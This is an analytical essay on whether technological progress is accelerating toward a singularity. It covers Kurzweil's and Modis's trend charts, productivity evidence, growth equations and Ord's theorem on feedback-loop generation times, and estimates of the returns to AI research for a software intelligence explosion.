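Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration outside computing is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots how long ago each major event happened, from the origin of life to the personal computer, against the time until the next event. The gaps shrink from two billion years between the first life and the next major kind of cell to 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples, and the points lie close to a straight line.

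The pattern does not depend on Kurzweil's personal selection of events. To answer the worry that he chose events to fit, he combined 15 lists of key events from sources that included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The dates scatter more, but they still follow the line. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* adds that Alexander Panov had reached similar conclusions in 2003 from entirely different sources.

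But the 15 lists are not fully independent. Two are by Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who became one of Kurzweil's main critics. More importantly, all the compilers lived in modern times, and people know and care more about recent events. Someone listing the turning points of their own life might name a wedding ten years ago, a new job last year, a holiday last month and a haircut last week. That list would also form a fairly straight line on logarithmic axes.

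The axes also make such a line more likely. An event's gap can't be longer than the time between it and the present, because the next event on the list has already happened, so no points can fall in half of the chart. On a scale spanning ten powers of ten, a gap that is wrong by a factor of two still falls close to the trend. And if each gap is a fixed share of the time left before the present, say 60 per cent, an event 1,000 years ago is followed by others 400, 160 and 64 years ago. The dates cluster near the present because the chart measures time from the present.

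Kevin Drum, in the *Washington Monthly* (2005), noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before its publication. When he extended the line to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, generalised the objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a post on his blog The Technium. Kelly wrote that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have shown a singularity that year.

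Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He argued that a forecaster may extend a trend only when time is plotted on a linear scale, and only after checking that the technologies behind the trend will not reach their limits. He said the chart was meant only to show past acceleration. He agreed with Kelly that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a discrete event, but said smooth growth can still have sudden effects. His example was the early internet, where growth from 10,000 to 20,000 computers mattered only to a few thousand scientists, while a later doubling from 10 million changed society.

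This reply answers the objection about weekly inventions, but it also means the chart has no value as a forecast. Kurzweil can then base his dates only on the computing trends, which don't show whether other technologies will advance as quickly.

### Modis and the missing milestones

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, accepts that change has accelerated but argues that it cannot continue to do so. He holds that natural growth follows a logistic S-curve,

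*X*(*t*) = *M*/(1 + e^(−α(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *M* is the ceiling, α sets the steepness and *t*₀ is the midpoint. The early part looks exponential. When growth has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a factor of only 1/(1 − *p*). At 13 per cent of the ceiling, the difference is 15 per cent. Kurzweil would reply that a new S-curve replaces each exhausted one, but Modis argues that the whole chain also follows a larger S-curve, which flattens in turn.

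Early data cannot rule out a ceiling or show where it is, and some of Modis's own ceilings have proved too low. He thought internet use in the United States had levelled off at 72 per cent of the population, but more than 90 per cent of Americans now use it. He also expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to level off at no more than about eight times the number when he wrote. But the graphics processor in the Titan supercomputer of 2012 had 7.1 billion transistors, and each of the two chips in Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 104 billion, nearly 15 times as many. The number doubled roughly every three years, so progress slowed but did not stop where he expected.

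Modis also tested general acceleration using 28 "canonical" milestones, which he had combined from several lists and which Kurzweil reproduced in his book. Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He treated all the milestones as equally important, so the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the time until the next one. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024), which grew out of a 2021 talk, compares an exponential and a logistic curve fitted to these values. The exponential put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. The logistic put the next two in 2033 and 2078. Modis had seen no such milestone by 2021, and he concluded that change was about to slow.

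Modis's count of milestones depends on his judgement of what deserves to be one, and a technology may take decades to show its importance. He soon had to revise the count. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. The exponential curve had predicted such an event 14 years too early, and the logistic curve ten years too late. Since both curves missed by a decade or more, this single event gives little reason to prefer either.

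He then fitted a new logistic curve to the human milestones alone, starting with the domestication of fire, which puts the next one at about 2050. His later table dates the four most recent milestones to 1903, 1949, 1995 and 2023, with gaps of 46, 46 and 28 years. The last gap is the shortest so far, and the only sign of a slowdown is that the gaps used to shrink faster, from 287 years to 103 and then to 46. Dating the 2023 milestone, modern AI, from AlexNet in 2012 would cut the last gap to 17 years and remove most of that sign. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) calls the approach a heuristic rather than a precise measure, which seems right.

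Although Modis doubts the singularity, he expects breakthroughs to arrive in clusters. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he suggested that the 2033 milestone might combine AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He now expects a milestone around 2050 that would probably combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. But his method itself creates clusters. For the 2025 paper, he sorted 128 events into time bins that grow wider towards the past and turned each group into one milestone, so technologies that arrived decades apart can count as a single breakthrough. The milestone near 1900 merges 19 events, including the First World War.

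### Patents, researchers and productivity

Several researchers have tried to measure innovation without choosing milestones by hand. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner took more than 7,000 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. He also divided the number of US patents granted to residents by the country's population. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* says innovation per person peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure, and that Huebner is as "kooky" as Kurzweil.

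The main problem with Huebner's measure is that it divides innovations by population. The world had about 1.4 billion people in 1873 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so annual innovations had to increase more than fourfold to keep his ratio level. People everywhere can use an invention, so the total number matters more than the number per person for how fast technology advances. His list probably also omits recent inventions whose importance was not yet clear, which is the opposite of the bias in Kurzweil's chart.

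Patents granted to US residents, relative to population, have since risen above their 1916 level. The US patent office granted about 44,000 patents that year, so residents received at most 430 per million people. In 2019 they received about 500 per million. This rise contradicts the permanent decline that Huebner thought he had found, though it does not prove that invention has recovered, because companies also patent for legal and commercial reasons.

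In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) asked how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. They divided the technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. If steady growth requires ever more researchers, each one is contributing less.

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at about 35 per cent a year, but the research effort behind that growth rose 18-fold between the early 1970s and 2014. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or nearly 7 per cent a year. In medicine, the number of new drugs approved for each unit of research fell by a factor of about five between 1970 and 2015. Across the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s, while research productivity fell by a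 factor of 41. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. A researcher in 2014 helped to add far more transistors to a chip than one in 1971 did, but those transistors were a smaller percentage increase. Percentages are the right measure for testing a claim that growth is exponential or faster. The findings support Kurzweil's view that successful technologies attract more resources. But he thought those resources would make growth speed up, whereas in chips an 18-fold increase in resources only kept the growth rate steady.

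In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon tracked total factor productivity across the whole US economy. This is the part of economic growth left after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital, and it is a rough indicator of technical progress. It grew by 1.89 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970, but by only 0.57 per cent a year between 1970 and 1994. Computers and the internet helped raise the rate to 1.03 per cent between 1994 and 2004, but it fell to 0.40 per cent between 2004 and 2014.

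If the pace of progress had doubled every decade since 1970, it would have been 16 times as fast by 2010. By Gordon's measure, it was about a fifth of the earlier rate. He argues that electricity, running water, cars and modern medicine transformed nearly every part of life between 1870 and 1970, and that digital technology has mainly affected entertainment, communication and information.

Economic statistics miss much of the value of free digital services, as critics point out, but they also missed much of the value of earlier inventions, such as clean water and antibiotics. The hidden gains would support the idea of general acceleration only if they had grown enough to more than offset the measured slowdown. Some physical technologies have also slowed by measures other than economic statistics. Passengers today fly no faster than they did on the first Boeing 707s in 1958.

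### The very long run

A century is short compared with the period that Kurzweil's chart covers, and over thousands of years the case for acceleration is much better. The economist Michael Kremer tested it in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), using estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. In his model, more people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and the larger population then has still more ideas. Before modern times, extra food mostly produced more people rather than higher incomes, so population is a rough guide to technology. The model predicts that the growth rate of population should rise in proportion to its size, and over most of the record it roughly does. (Growth of this kind would reach infinity at a finite date.)

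Kremer also found a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa. Regions with more land could support more people at the start, and by 1500 they generally had more advanced technology and denser populations, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. There are only five regions to compare, they also differed in climate, crops and animals, and the oldest population estimates are close to guesses. Still, the ordering supports the idea that technology accelerated as the number of possible inventors grew.

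That feedback loop weakened in the 20th century, when richer families began having fewer children. World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent.

Robin Hanson, also an economist, fitted a different pattern to the long record. *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes world output as a series of periods, each with a roughly steady growth rate, separated by fairly quick transitions. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years after farming spread, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Farming thus made growth nearly 280 times as fast, and industry made it 60 times as fast again. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two transitions are far too few to show whether another will happen or how large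 it would be.

The early data are so poor that it is hard to tell Kremer's continuous acceleration from Hanson's separate modes. Their implications for the present differ, because Hanson's modes allow decades without any acceleration before a sudden change, and that pattern fits the last century better. Hanson's transitions between modes are also the closest historical precedent for many technologies advancing together. During the Industrial Revolution, textiles, iron, steam power and transport all improved, and each helped the others. But Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, James Watt patented his improved design in 1769, and the first inter-city railway opened in 1830. These advances span 118 years, so they would fail a five-year test, although they count as one event on the scale of human history.

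### One fast field in a slower economy

The record does not show all technology accelerating together. Over the past century, computing per dollar improved quickly enough to transform many industries, while drug discovery became less productive and overall economic growth slowed. Over much longer periods, the pace of change has risen enormously, probably through a few large changes in growth rate. Computing now fits Kurzweil's law less well than it did in 2001, because chip makers need ever more researchers to sustain their progress.

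AI has improved faster since 2024 than in the years before, which is evidence of acceleration in software. It may also mark the start of a new growth mode in Hanson's sense, but he defines his modes by the output of the whole economy. World output was still growing by only about 3 per cent a year in 2025, a rate at which it doubles every 23 years.

Kurzweil's claim that centuries of progress will be compressed into years requires hardware, software and engineering to accelerate at the same pace, and so far they have not. The breakthroughs could still come close together if AI sped up chip manufacturing and construction to match its own pace. AI would then have caused the other breakthroughs, which is the common-cause argument rather than the argument from trends.

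## Growth that reaches infinity and growth that is merely fast

Even if AI speeds up chip making and construction, the gaps between breakthroughs will depend on how the feedback loop grows. Some loops grow at a steady percentage rate. Others grow super-exponentially, meaning that the rate itself keeps rising. In the most extreme case, a finite-time singularity, the quantity passes every finite limit before a fixed date. If a real loop could grow that way, it would be the best mathematical reason to expect breakthroughs of very different difficulty to arrive together.

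### The growth equation

Economists and AI researchers often describe a feedback loop with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*.

Here *A* is some measure of capability, such as the speed of AI systems, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is growing. The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The growth exponent *p* determines how strongly the growth rate depends on present capability.

If *p* is exactly one, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long, as with savings at a fixed rate of interest. If *p* is below one, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If *p* is above one, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so even an endless series of doublings takes a finite time. The curve is then a hyperbola that reaches infinity at

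*t** = 1/((*p* − 1)*kA*₀^(*p*−1)),

where *A*₀ is the starting value. The table shows four cases in which the first doubling takes two years.

| *p* | Length of each doubling | Time to grow 1,000-fold | When *A* becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times the last | about 150 years | never |
| 1 | same as the last | about 20 years | never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times the last | about 15 years | after 30 years |
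| 2 | half the last | just under 4 years | after 4 years |

Moving *p* closer to one postpones the date, but growth still reaches infinity in finite time as long as *p* is above one. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the exponent as (*n* + 1)/*n* and found that, in suitable units, growth reaches infinity at time *n*. In the table's terms, an exponent of 1.01 would put that date about 290 years away. If growth is always at least as fast as the equation requires, with *p* above one, the formula gives the latest possible date, a standard result that Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) use in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*.

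With *p* at two, *A* takes almost the whole four years to grow from 1 to 1,000, then a day and a half to grow from 1,000 to a million. Suppose that automating software research needs a thousandfold gain in *A* and automating factories needs a millionfold gain. The two breakthroughs would then come a day and a half apart, compared with 20 years apart if *p* were one.

The size of *p* depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) imagined computers adding to the world's knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power. If knowledge makes each computer proportionally faster, growth is exponential. If it also proportionally increases the number of computers, total power rises with the square of knowledge, and growth reaches infinity on a finite date. In a message quoted in *Re: Hans Moravec* (Hanson,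 1999), the programmer Hal Finney objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people.

Recent models include both of Finney's effects. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how they combine when AI systems do all the research and *A* is the efficiency with which they use a fixed stock of computers. Doubling *A* doubles the number of artificial researchers, which multiplies research output by 2^λ, where λ is less than one if researchers duplicate one another's work. A second number, β, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The growth exponent is then

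*p* = 1 + λ − β,

which is above one whenever λ is larger than β. That is also the condition for the returns to research to exceed one. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out that this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. The researchers become more numerous without becoming any cleverer, so a model that also included gains in intelligence might grow faster.

### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

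In the growth equation, all super-exponential growth ends in a singularity. Ord's counterexample shows that this comes from the choice of equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*.

If *A* starts above one, the solution is *A*₀^(e^*t*), a double exponential, in which the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially. The percentage growth rate rises without limit, so *A* eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential, but *A* is finite at every date.

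The difference lies in how long each doubling takes. Under this equation, the doubling times shrink roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third eight months and the fourth six months. Unlike a series in which each term is half the last, this one has no finite total. After ten years *A* has doubled 83 times and is about 10²⁵ times its original size, but it is still finite and still growing.

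For any equation of the form d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), a small gain d*A* takes time d*A*/*f*(*A*), so the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/*f*(*A*). A singularity occurs if that integral is finite. A small change in *f* can determine whether it is. Moravec found in 2003 that a growth rate of *A*(1 + log *A*) gives a double exponential with no singularity, but that squaring the logarithm produces one.

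Kurzweil preferred the version without infinity. In "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he proposed that knowledge *W* grows at the rate *W* + *W* ln *W*. He justified the logarithm by analogy with the internet, whose value to each user rises as more people join but does not double when membership doubles. He also found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. In his reply to Kevin Kelly, he explained that his singularity metaphor referred to a black hole's event horizon, not to a point of infinite density.

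Kurzweil's appendix also derives a double exponential another way, by assuming that the resources devoted to computing grow exponentially whatever happens to knowledge. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, questions that assumption because better technology would probably make the economy richer and so increase those resources. Sandberg argues that with any such feedback, growth again reaches infinity at a finite date.

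Historical data do not settle which form is right. The 2011 blog entry *singularity as phase transition* describes a statistical analysis of six long records of information storage, transmission and computing speed, five of which go back to the 19th century. The analysts could reject a plain exponential in all six. A hyperbola fitted better than Kurzweil's double exponential more often than not. This is good evidence that growth in these technologies was super-exponential, but weak evidence of a coming singularity, because the two curves can look much alike until shortly before the hyperbola becomes vertical.

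### Solomonoff's loop, with and without a floor

The first mathematical model of an AI feedback loop came from Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when human computer scientists work alone. Once machines can do the same work, money spent on computers enlarges the research community, and a community twice the size halves the cost in two years instead of four. If *c* is the size of the community, with the human one counted as 1, and *R* is the rate of spending, his assumptions lead to

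d*c*/d*t* = *a*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*, with *a* = (ln 2)/4.

The squared term makes *c* infinite on a finite date for any positive *R*. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community, *c* becomes infinite in under five years. At a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth it takes between 21 and 22. Cutting the budget by 99 per cent makes the wait less than five times as long, because the feedback loop soon adds more to growth than the spending does.

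Solomonoff did not expect the equation to hold to the end. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. He called infinity "a bit high" but still thought the research community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

Ord retells the model in a simpler form. Artificial researchers work on making computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

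2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which the computers would be infinitely fast.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a new chip has to go through a factory. The first three doublings still take three and a half years, and every later one takes three months. By the end of year four, speed has risen 32-fold instead of becoming infinite. From then on it grows 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth. It passes 1,000 times its original value after five and a quarter years and a million times two and a half years later. Without the three-month minimum, those two points are less than two days apart.

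### Ord's theorem

A feedback loop's generation time is the time it takes to go around the loop once. Epidemiologists use the same term for the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. Ord's main result is that generation time, more than the size of each improvement, determines whether a loop's growth can reach infinity.

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain could immediately help to produce the next. Real feedback loops move in steps. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the room each time. Steps that short hardly matter to a listener, but an AI company may need months to train the next model.

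Let *T*ₙ be the time taken by the *n*th trip around the loop, and Δ*A*ₙ the gain in capability from that trip. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity on a finite date if, and only if,

Σ*T*ₙ is finite and Σ Δ*A*ₙ is infinite.

For capability to become infinite in a finite time, the loop must complete infinitely many trips in that time, and the gains from those trips must add up to more than any limit. A finite number of trips, each with a finite gain, cannot produce an infinite result. Infinitely many trips are not enough either if their gains add up to a finite total, such as ten. If both conditions hold, capability passes every level within that finite time.

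Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. If a loop starts with a capability of 1 and adds the square of its current capability once a year, its capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 in the fifth year. The continuous version of this rule, the growth equation with *p* at two, reaches infinity after one year, but the yearly version never does. By contrast, a loop that adds only 1 each time does reach infinity if each trip takes half as long as the last.

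A rising growth rate is therefore not a sign of a coming singularity. Ord's example is a capability that grows 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Even if that pattern continued for ever, the capability would be finite at every date.

Jafari and colleagues are more confident about measurement, and propose that companies estimate *p* from their own records by plotting the rate of improvement against capability on logarithmic scales and taking the slope. Ord accepts a slope above one as some evidence for an explosion but not as proof, because whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future course of the loop, and a slope measured over two years describes only that period. He also suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would strongly affect how an explosion unfolds.

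### Software, chips and factories have different floors

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero, and the shortest possible time varies enormously between loops. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, within seconds. A better way of training a model takes months to develop and use. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips, could take decades. New factories also have long lead times.

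A simple calculation shows how such differences affect whether breakthroughs arrive together. Suppose that software, chips and factories each have a loop that doubles output on every trip, and that the first trip takes two years in all three. In software and chips, each trip then takes half as long as the last, down to a minimum of one month for software and one year for chips. In factories, every trip takes two years. These minimums are invented for illustration.

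After four years, software has improved 64-fold, chips eightfold and factories fourfold. Two years later, the figures are about a billion, 32 and eight. The three loops started at the same pace and doubled by the same rule, so the differences between them come only from their floors.

Software improvement would probably hit limits long before a billionfold gain. Ord expects the very fast loops to run out of improvements quickly, because each changes only a small part of what makes AI better. A system that keeps rewriting its scaffold, for example, still uses the same model. Once the quick gains are gone, further progress has to wait for a slower loop to produce a new model or new chips.

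The loops also overlap. If an improved algorithm needs a new kind of chip, and the chip needs a new factory, the generation time covers all three steps, and the slowest step accounts for most of it. Speeding up the fastest loop does little to bring the three breakthroughs together. A forecaster who expects them to coincide needs a reason to think the minimum time for the slowest loop will fall.

### When only the measure becomes infinite

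A measure can go to infinity without anything impossible happening. Engineers often rate a machine by its mean time between failures. If an AI system makes one mistake in every ten hours of work, the figure is 10 hours. It rises to 1,000 hours if the system makes one mistake in every thousand hours, and to infinity if the system stops making mistakes altogether. The percentage of hours without a mistake goes from 90 to 99.9 to 100 over the same progress.

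Ord compares this with a mistake about black holes. The equations that Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916 contain an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from their choice of coordinates. The singularity at the centre, however, remains whichever coordinates they use.

The same problem affects a popular measure of AI progress. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system could do the kinds of tasks in METR's test with perfect reliability. Such a system might still learn slowly from experience or lack originality, and another system might do harder tasks with much less computing power.

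The choice of scale can also make steady progress look explosive, or the reverse. Chess programs have gained Elo rating points at a roughly constant pace, which looks like linear progress. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which an extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. The same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Taking logarithms can turn super-exponential growth into slower growth, but it cannot remove a true singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

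A singularity in one measure need not affect the others, which is a problem for the assumption that breakthroughs arrive together. If the efficiency of AI software became infinite, a company could run any existing program at no cost, but this would not produce any more chips. Ord doubts that it would give the company a system that was good at everything, because current training methods work best where a computer can check the answer.

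### Phases and ceilings

Ord sketches how an explosion might unfold if generation times have a floor. At first people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times reach their floor, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off. This sequence assumes that each generation improves capability by a constant percentage until the ceiling is near.

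Growth could stop at any of several limits. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than one made from some other material, and neural networks may have a similar limit. A system could also lack training data about skills that nobody has written down. Ord warns against assuming that an explosion would continue until machines were as intelligent as physics permits, because it could stop at one of these lower limits. Chips and algorithms could also reach their limits decades apart.

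The ultimate physical limits are remote but finite. Sandberg cites the Bekenstein bound, which limits the information that a region of space can hold. For a one-kilogram object about a metre across, the bound is on the order of 10⁴³ bits. A kilogram of today's densest storage drives holds roughly 10¹⁶ bits, which leaves room for about 90 doublings. At one doubling every three months, that would take a little over 22 years. Expanding into space would only delay the limit, because nothing travels faster than light, so the volume within reach grows no faster than the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually exceeds that.

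Energy sets a closer limit. Jafari and colleagues use Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on temperature. At room temperature, a one-gigawatt data centre could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. They argue that a cap on power can therefore rule out runaway growth. The cap does limit conventional computing, but a better algorithm can get more capability from the same number of operations, so capability could still rise a great deal under the cap.

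Growth can be disruptive without being super-exponential. Ord gives the example of AI that simply makes research ten times as fast, so each year brings what used to be a decade of progress. If chips and factories shared that speed-up, breakthroughs that would have come 30 years apart would come three years apart. If software alone sped up, the gap between it and chips and factories would usually widen.

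### Models that fit only part of the path

Some economists reject any value of *p* above one in these equations, on the grounds that nothing real becomes infinite. Sandberg replies that a model can be useful without being valid for ever. Newton's theory of gravity also gives infinite forces when two point masses meet, and astronomers still use it to predict orbits. Ord makes the same defence and doubts that anyone in the field expects actual infinity. If a hyperbola describes a thousandfold rise in capability better than an exponential does, it is useful even if it stops fitting afterwards.

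World population is a real example. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a hyperbola in *Science* that fitted about 2,000 years of population estimates and reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. As of October 2026 that date is about five weeks away. Their formula gives a present population of more than a trillion, but the true figure is a little over eight billion. As Sandberg notes, the curve has not fitted since about 1970.

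*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report led by Google DeepMind researchers on progress beyond human-level AI, says that AI research done by AI could produce hyperbolic growth, but calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. In finite systems, friction usually bends the curve into an S-shape long before the singularity. The report says that nobody knows when this would happen to AI, because the automation of AI research has only just begun. It conservatively estimates that effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, is growing about tenfold a year, which is very fast but exponential rather than hyperbolic.

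The defence works well for the claim that AI could improve extremely quickly, but much less well for the claim that different breakthroughs must coincide. A hyperbola brings breakthroughs close together mainly in its last stretch, which its defenders agree will not happen. Without that stretch, the spacing depends on the floor. In Solomonoff's loop with a three-month floor, the thousandfold and millionfold gains were two and a half years apart, which passes a five-year test. They would fail it with a one-year floor, which would put them ten years apart.

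## Whether software can keep accelerating on its own

Software has the shortest loop of the three. The second premise of the common-cause argument is that this loop can keep speeding up while the stock of chips stays the same. Economists call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute (computing power). If this is possible, an intelligence explosion does not need a simultaneous hardware breakthrough. Otherwise, software progress will depend on new chips, and the two fields will advance together at the pace of the slower one.

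### When the loop speeds up and when it fizzles

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A company has a fixed stock of computers running one artificial researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third needs 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing.

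Now suppose that each doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second needs three papers and takes six weeks, and the third takes about five weeks. Every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so mathematically the software becomes infinitely efficient after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, and progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the number of papers needed. Since the workforce doubles each time, each doubling must take less than twice as many papers as the last.

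Economists express the same contest in an equation that Charles Jones introduced to describe economic growth:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1−β).

Here *A* is the efficiency of the software, *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. As in Ord's formula, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

When AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency with which the software uses it, so *L* = *CA*. Putting this into the equation and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

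(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ *A*^(λ−β).

With *C* fixed, only *A* changes on the right-hand side. As *A* rises, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually state this condition as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research. Progress accelerates if *r* is above one. An *r* of two means software efficiency doubles twice each time cumulative research doubles. In the example, *r* is 0.63 when progress slows and 1.71 when it accelerates.

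Ord uses the letter *r* for the growth exponent 1 + λ − β, which this report calls *p*. This report's *r* and *p* pass one at the same point, but elsewhere they can differ widely. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, *r* is 2 and *p* is only 1.3. Someone who mistakenly used 2 as the growth exponent would forecast much more explosive growth.

Economists can estimate *r* before machines do any research. If research effort and software efficiency have both grown at steady rates, λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency. So *r*, the returns to research, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles every year while effort doubles every two years, *r* is two.

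### Estimates from past research

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimate *r* for particular kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. Their best data are for Stockfish, a chess program, because chess ratings record its progress at many dates. They estimate its *r* at 0.825, below the threshold. The table shows their results for four other fields, with central estimates as Eth and Davidson report them.

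| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

All four central estimates are above one, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes a fizzle, and those programs have little in common with the systems that might automate AI research. Erdil and colleagues warn that the simple method of dividing one growth rate by another probably greatly overstates the returns in chess. A more basic worry is whether the measured research effort drives the measured progress at all. They found good statistical evidence that it does in chess, but remarkably weak evidence for total factor productivity,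 the usual measure of technical progress across a whole economy.

Eth and Davidson add a rough figure for algorithms in general. On large problems, the typical algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about four, though the same method overstates the returns in chess. They then allow up to a factor of two for improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools, and up to another factor of two for new capabilities, which measures of efficiency miss. Their best guess for *r* is between one and four. Holding hardware fixed lowers it to between 0.5 and two, for reasons to do with experiments. The adjustments are largely judgement, and they are big enough to move the result to either side of the threshold.

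Newer estimates include language models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field. Its central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields extend down to 0.73 and 0.38.

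Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. Language models use residual connections, an idea that came largely from computer vision, so a count of papers on language misses some of the work behind these models. They also had only an average rate of improvement for the software, so they had to assume that progress had been steady.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure of research effort, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on compute from 2022 to 2025. In continuous rates, where 0.69 means doubling every year, staff grew at 0.85 a year and compute at 1.3. They give compute about two-thirds of the weight, so total research input grew at about 1.15 a year. Over the same period, the training efficiency of language models grew at about 1.1 a year. Dividing efficiency growth by input growth gives an *r* of about 0.96, just below the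 threshold, whereas the first measure put *r* well above it for the same kind of software.

### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

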